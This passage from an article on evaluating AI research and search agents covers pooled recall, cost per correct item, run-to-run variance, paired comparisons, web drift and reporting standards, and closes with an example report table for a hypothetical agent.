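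Dividing all the correct items an agent found by all the items in both pools avoids the reversal. X found 50 and Y found 36, and both counts are divided by the same total, so X scores higher whatever that total is. However, the caterers then dominate the result. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026) pools recall over all queries, while *ScholarStack* (2026) averages the recall of each query. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these are different quantities when questions need different numbers of items, so a report has to name the one it uses.

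In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for research agents, Bragg, D'Arcy and their co-workers at the Allen Institute for AI try to allow for the missing items. When a paper search has no complete answer list, they estimate the total by multiplying the size of a union of search results by a factor between 2 and 10. Applied to the 104 companies in the running example, this would put A's recall between 8% and 38%. The factor doesn't change how agents rank by recall on one question. It can change the ranking in their benchmark, which takes a harmonic mean, much like F1, of estimated recall and a score for putting relevant papers first, then averages over queries.

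### Scores that need no total

The simplest alternative to recall is the **number of correct items found**. On a single question, it ranks agents exactly as recall does. Wrong items don't lower the count, so the directory of 10,000 firms that contains all 160 manufacturers would rank first. Counts also can't be compared across questions, since 80 companies might be nearly all that exist for one question and a small fraction for another.

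**The count of items found by no other agent** is useful to a customer who already has one agent and is considering a second. NewsCatcher reports that its product and Exa together cover about 94% of the pool, compared with 80% for its product alone. But the count depends heavily on which other agents took part. A found 36 companies that no other agent found. If the evaluator added a second run of A that repeated 30 of them, A's count would fall to 6. Matching errors and wrongly accepted items raise the count, because they usually look like unique finds.

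NewsCatcher has the lower **cost per correct item**, at $0.185 per event against $0.290 for Exa. These figures leave out the customer's time. If a person earning $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each returned event, checking adds $3.96 per correct event for NewsCatcher and $2.99 for Exa, because a smaller share of Exa's events are wrong. Exa is then cheaper overall.

An average cost also hides how expensive the last items are. Parallel gives the cost of 1,000 correct matches for each of its three products, and the recall figures allow a rough estimate of what each additional match costs:

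| Product | Pooled recall | Average cost per correct match | Cost per additional match over the product above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindAll Base | 30.3% | $0.06 | |
| FindAll Core | 52.5% | $0.23 | $0.46 |
| FindAll Pro | 61.3% | $1.43 | $8.59 |

A customer who moves from Core to Pro pays about $8.59 for each extra match, six times Pro's average cost per match. An investor looking for drug candidates would readily pay that, but a company collecting sales leads probably wouldn't.

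**Recall at a fixed list length** counts the same number of results from each agent, so a long list has no advantage. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for papers, reports recall after 25 papers, after 100, and at whatever length the agent stopped. Recall can't reach 100% when there are more correct items than results counted. If 104 manufacturers exist, the best possible recall after 25 companies is 24%. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes an astrophysics research system, reports the best possible recall next to its result. A perfect ranking would have reached 94.4% after ten papers, and the system reached 49.7%. Calculating the score requires a ranked list and, in principle, the total number of correct items, although the order of the agents on a single question is the same without that total.

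*Idea2Prior* (2026) avoids needing the total number of correct answers by checking whether one known paper appears among five results. *Idea2Prior* notes that the other four may also be relevant. The check is therefore weak evidence of how complete a list is.

### Whether scores without recall predict answer quality

In December 2025, Schwartz and colleagues tested whether an evaluator can do without the total number of relevant documents, using questions for which they knew it. The questions came from sets of research abstracts, encyclopedia passages and web search results, and four small search models retrieved documents for them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote two answers to each question, one from the retrieved documents and one from all the relevant documents, and graded their similarity from 1 to 5. The three authors graded 96 of the answers themselves, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with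 them about as well as they agreed with one another.

With nearly 536,000 graded answers, the team compared four measures of the retrieved documents by how well each one's ranking matched the ranking by grade:

| Measure | Total it uses |
|---|---|
| F | The true total |
| F with an estimate | Relevant documents among twice as many results |
| nDCG, which rewards relevant documents near the top | None |
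| T, the team's own score | None |

T weighs the number of relevant documents against the share of irrelevant ones. It did better than F on research abstracts and on single sentences from encyclopedia articles, but worse on web search results. nDCG was mostly worse than F. Surprisingly, when the search returned many more documents than were relevant, F with an estimated total sometimes did better than F with the true total. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that the relevant documents near the top matter more to the answer than the rest.

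None of the measures was a strong predictor. The best rank correlation in each part of the data was between 0.22 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The comparison also favoured F and T, because the team picked the value of their weight that worked best for each part of the data, and nDCG has no such weight.

The result doesn't carry over to long lists. With equal weights, the penalty in T is at most half a point, the value of one correct item. Agent A would score 39.9, and the 10,000-firm directory 79.5.

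### Repeated runs

An agent rarely returns the same list twice, so comparing agents on one run each partly measures luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in 12 configurations, ten times each, on 500 software tasks. Each configuration's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero did not remove the variation. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 percentage points may be noise.

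A few repeated runs may not help much. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), another test of coding agents, the weaker of two combinations of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible three-run comparisons. Detecting the widest gap between combinations would have taken about 20 runs of each, and detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

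Search adds to the variation between runs. *TaxoBench* (2026) ran every model three times and found very little variation when the models received a fixed set of papers, but more when they had to find the papers themselves. The strongest and weakest groups of models stayed the same. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that AI search engines cited when asked the same thing repeatedly. The overlap between two runs was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

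Variation also depends on the question. In the ten reports that Pykälä and Kaski collected from Google's agent, agreement was highest for hacking groups and geopolitical actors, which form small and well-known sets, and near zero for security products. Agreement on semiconductor equipment manufacturers would probably fall between the two, with agreement on small workshops closer to that on security products.

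A report on repeated runs should give the average recall, the range, and the numbers of correct items found in at least one run and in every run. Bjarnason and colleagues give equivalent figures for software tasks, where one agent solved 34% in an average run, 53% in at least one of five attempts, and 16% in all five. The 16% matters most to a customer who will run the agent once a month and compare the lists, while a customer who can pay for five runs each time should look at the 53%.

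Cost limits how many times each agent can be run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran most agents 64 times per question, but OpenAI's o4-mini deep research only 8 times. It counted runs that timed out as wrong answers. Dropping them would have made unreliable agents look better.

### Paired comparisons and the number of questions

Repeated runs on one question show how much an agent's score varies by chance, but not whether the agent that does better on that question does better on others. To find that out, the evaluator needs more questions and should give every agent the same ones.

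Suppose A and B each answer 40 questions, and each agent's recall varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points. Hard questions tend to be hard for both agents, so their recalls rise and fall together. If s is the standard deviation, r the correlation between the agents and n the number of questions, the margin of error on the difference between their average recalls is

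1.96 × √(2 × s² × (1 − r) / n)

With a correlation of 0.8, the margin is 5 points. If each agent had answered a different set of 40 questions, the correlation would be zero and the margin 11 points. A 7-point lead would then be inconclusive, although it exceeds the margin for the paired test.

With the same figures, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs about 20 questions if the difference is 10 points, 80 if it is 5 points, and 490 if it is 2 points. By this standard, the tests by Parallel and NewsCatcher, with 40 and 32 questions, have enough questions to confirm those companies' large leads but not to rank products with similar scores.

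*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found seven pairs of language models within 2 points of each other on a public leaderboard. Four statistical tests all failed to detect a difference between the models in six of these pairs, and gave conflicting results for the seventh.

Three runs on each of 40 questions give 120 results, but they provide less information than single runs on 120 different questions, because results on the same question tend to be similar. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering on Korean policy reports, takes the difference between systems on each question and groups related results when calculating the margin of error. For a fixed total number of runs, adding new questions reduces the margin of error more than repeating the same ones. New questions also take more work, because each new list question needs its own rules, pool and verdicts.

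Evaluators also need to apply the same standard to every difference in a paper. Xue and Xu warn readers not to make much of a 2.2-point drop in recall between small and large models on their rejudged fashion benchmark, because the drop is small compared with the noise in the judging. The same warning applies to their own model's lead on that benchmark, which is 0.3 points.

### A web that changes between runs

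Two agents that search on different days may get different results for the same query. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained for research tasks, reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results when sent the same query twice at nearly the same moment, and that the results had changed more a week later. Pykälä and Kaski made all ten requests to Google's agent within a short time, but still could not rule out that changes in the web caused some of the differences.

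The evaluator should run the agents at the same time, and alternate them if there are several runs. If agent D searches a month after agent A, part of D's advantage may come from a trade directory that put its member list online in the meantime. Rerunning A on the same day as D would show whether the timing mattered.

Bragg and colleagues go further and freeze the collection. Their search tool returns only papers from before a set date, which is 1 June 2025 for the paper-finding test, so they could test agents over several months without new papers affecting the scores. Agents can also use their own search tools, but the leaderboard labels those that do. Freezing works for papers because they have publication dates and change little afterwards. The evaluator can't freeze the web for the semiconductor request, but can save a copy of every page that a verdict depends on.

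### What published evaluations state and leave out

TREC set a high standard for reporting. For its 1999 pool, the organisers reported how many groups contributed, how many results they took from each, how many documents the assessors judged, and how many they accepted as relevant. They also kept the judgements and the original results, which let others retest the pool two decades later.

Companies that sell search agents publish less:

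| | Parallel, November 2025 | NewsCatcher, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40, with three examples | 32, with the full list on request |
| Members of the pool | Six systems, three of them its own | Five products, one of them its own |
| Size of the pool | Not given | 6,025 events |
| Precision | Not given | Given, with the share of unchecked items for some rivals |
| Cost | Per 1,000 correct matches | Per correct event and in total |
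| Questions the company's own product lost | Not given | 5, all named |
| Intervals | None | None |
| Repeated runs | None | None |

Parallel's page doesn't report precision, so a reader can't tell whether FindAll Pro reaches 61% recall with few wrong matches or many. The page is also inconsistent about cost. It defines the figures as dollars per 1,000 correct matches, but labels them as dollars per 1,000 requests in a note under the chart. It lists Anthropic's cost as $1,140 in the chart and $1,000 in the table.

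NewsCatcher is much more open, particularly about losing to Exa and Parallel on questions with few events. It also calls F1 the best figure for comparing its two benchmarks, because it accounts for both precision and recall. But F1 depends on the pool, and the two benchmarks had different pools because their questions and competitors differed.

Academic papers also vary in what they report. *AstroGenesis* reports 92% recall for its pool of candidates, but warns that the list of relevant papers came partly from that pool. *ScholarQuest* gives 95% intervals for recall, calculated by repeatedly drawing a random set of its questions and recomputing the score. Bragg and colleagues give intervals for both scores and costs, and calculate every agent's cost from one saved price list so that a price cut doesn't make a later agent look more efficient. Xue and Xu disclose that eight of the twelve systems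 in their pool were variants of their own model. They also repeated the pooling on two other benchmarks, where the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

Releasing the data is more useful to readers than any single figure. *QO-Bench* publishes its questions, answer key, prompts, predictions and scoring code. Licences prevent it from publishing the full news articles, so it gives their identifiers instead.

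### A report for agent A

The following report covers agent A on the semiconductor request. Earlier sections derive most of the figures.

| Line | What the report states | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Companies that make chip equipment and had a factory, service centre or engineering site in a listed country; sales offices don't count | Whether the list answers the reader's own question |
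| Dates | Conditions and evidence as of 30 June 2026; all agents ran on 1 July | Whether a later agent had newer information |
| Precision | 80% (80 of 100 distinct companies); interval 71% to 87% | How many wrong companies to expect |
| Unjudged items | 0 of 100; 10 needed a second source | Whether precision could change as more verdicts come in |
| Pooled recall | 77% (80 of 104); pool of A, B and C, one run each | Who supplied the answer key |
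| Leave-one-out recall | 65% (44 of 68) | How much of the 77% comes from A's own finds |
| Limit from overlap | Recall at most about 60%, if the agents' finds are not negatively related | Whether the pool is missing many companies |
| Lower limit on recall | None, because there was no audit sample | Whether anyone looked outside the pool |
| F1 | A leads B and C at any total of 104 or more | Whether the ranking depends on missing companies |
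| Grader | A person judged every company; a model accepted 68 of the 80 correct ones and rejected 18 of the 20 wrong ones | What a cheaper, model-graded test would have reported |
| Cost | $24 for the run, or $0.30 per correct company, at prices on 1 July; about 12 hours to judge the pool | Whether another agent is better value |

The grader judged all 100 companies, so the interval on precision matters only to readers who want to predict how A would do on a similar request. It is probably too narrow for that, because A could completely misread another request. Estimating how often that happens would require testing A on more requests.

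The report should give all three recall figures, because they rest on different assumptions and the 77% alone would mislead a reader. It should also give the small counts behind the 60%, such as the 10 companies that A and C shared and B missed, to show how far the limit would move if the matching had missed a few. If the evaluator had also built an independent list, the report should include its result and the source of the names.

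The grader's error rates are also uncertain. If the grader rejects 18 of 20 wrong companies, that result is consistent with a specificity of 70% to 97%. Readers can calculate this range only if the report includes the counts.

The report should also say that A ran only once, so we don't know how much its recall varies between runs. If the budget allows one addition, four more runs of each agent would probably be more useful than measuring any of these figures more precisely.

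Finally, the evaluator should publish the three lists, every verdict with its evidence, and the names it merged as one company. Anyone with those files can then rescore A when agent D adds companies to the pool.
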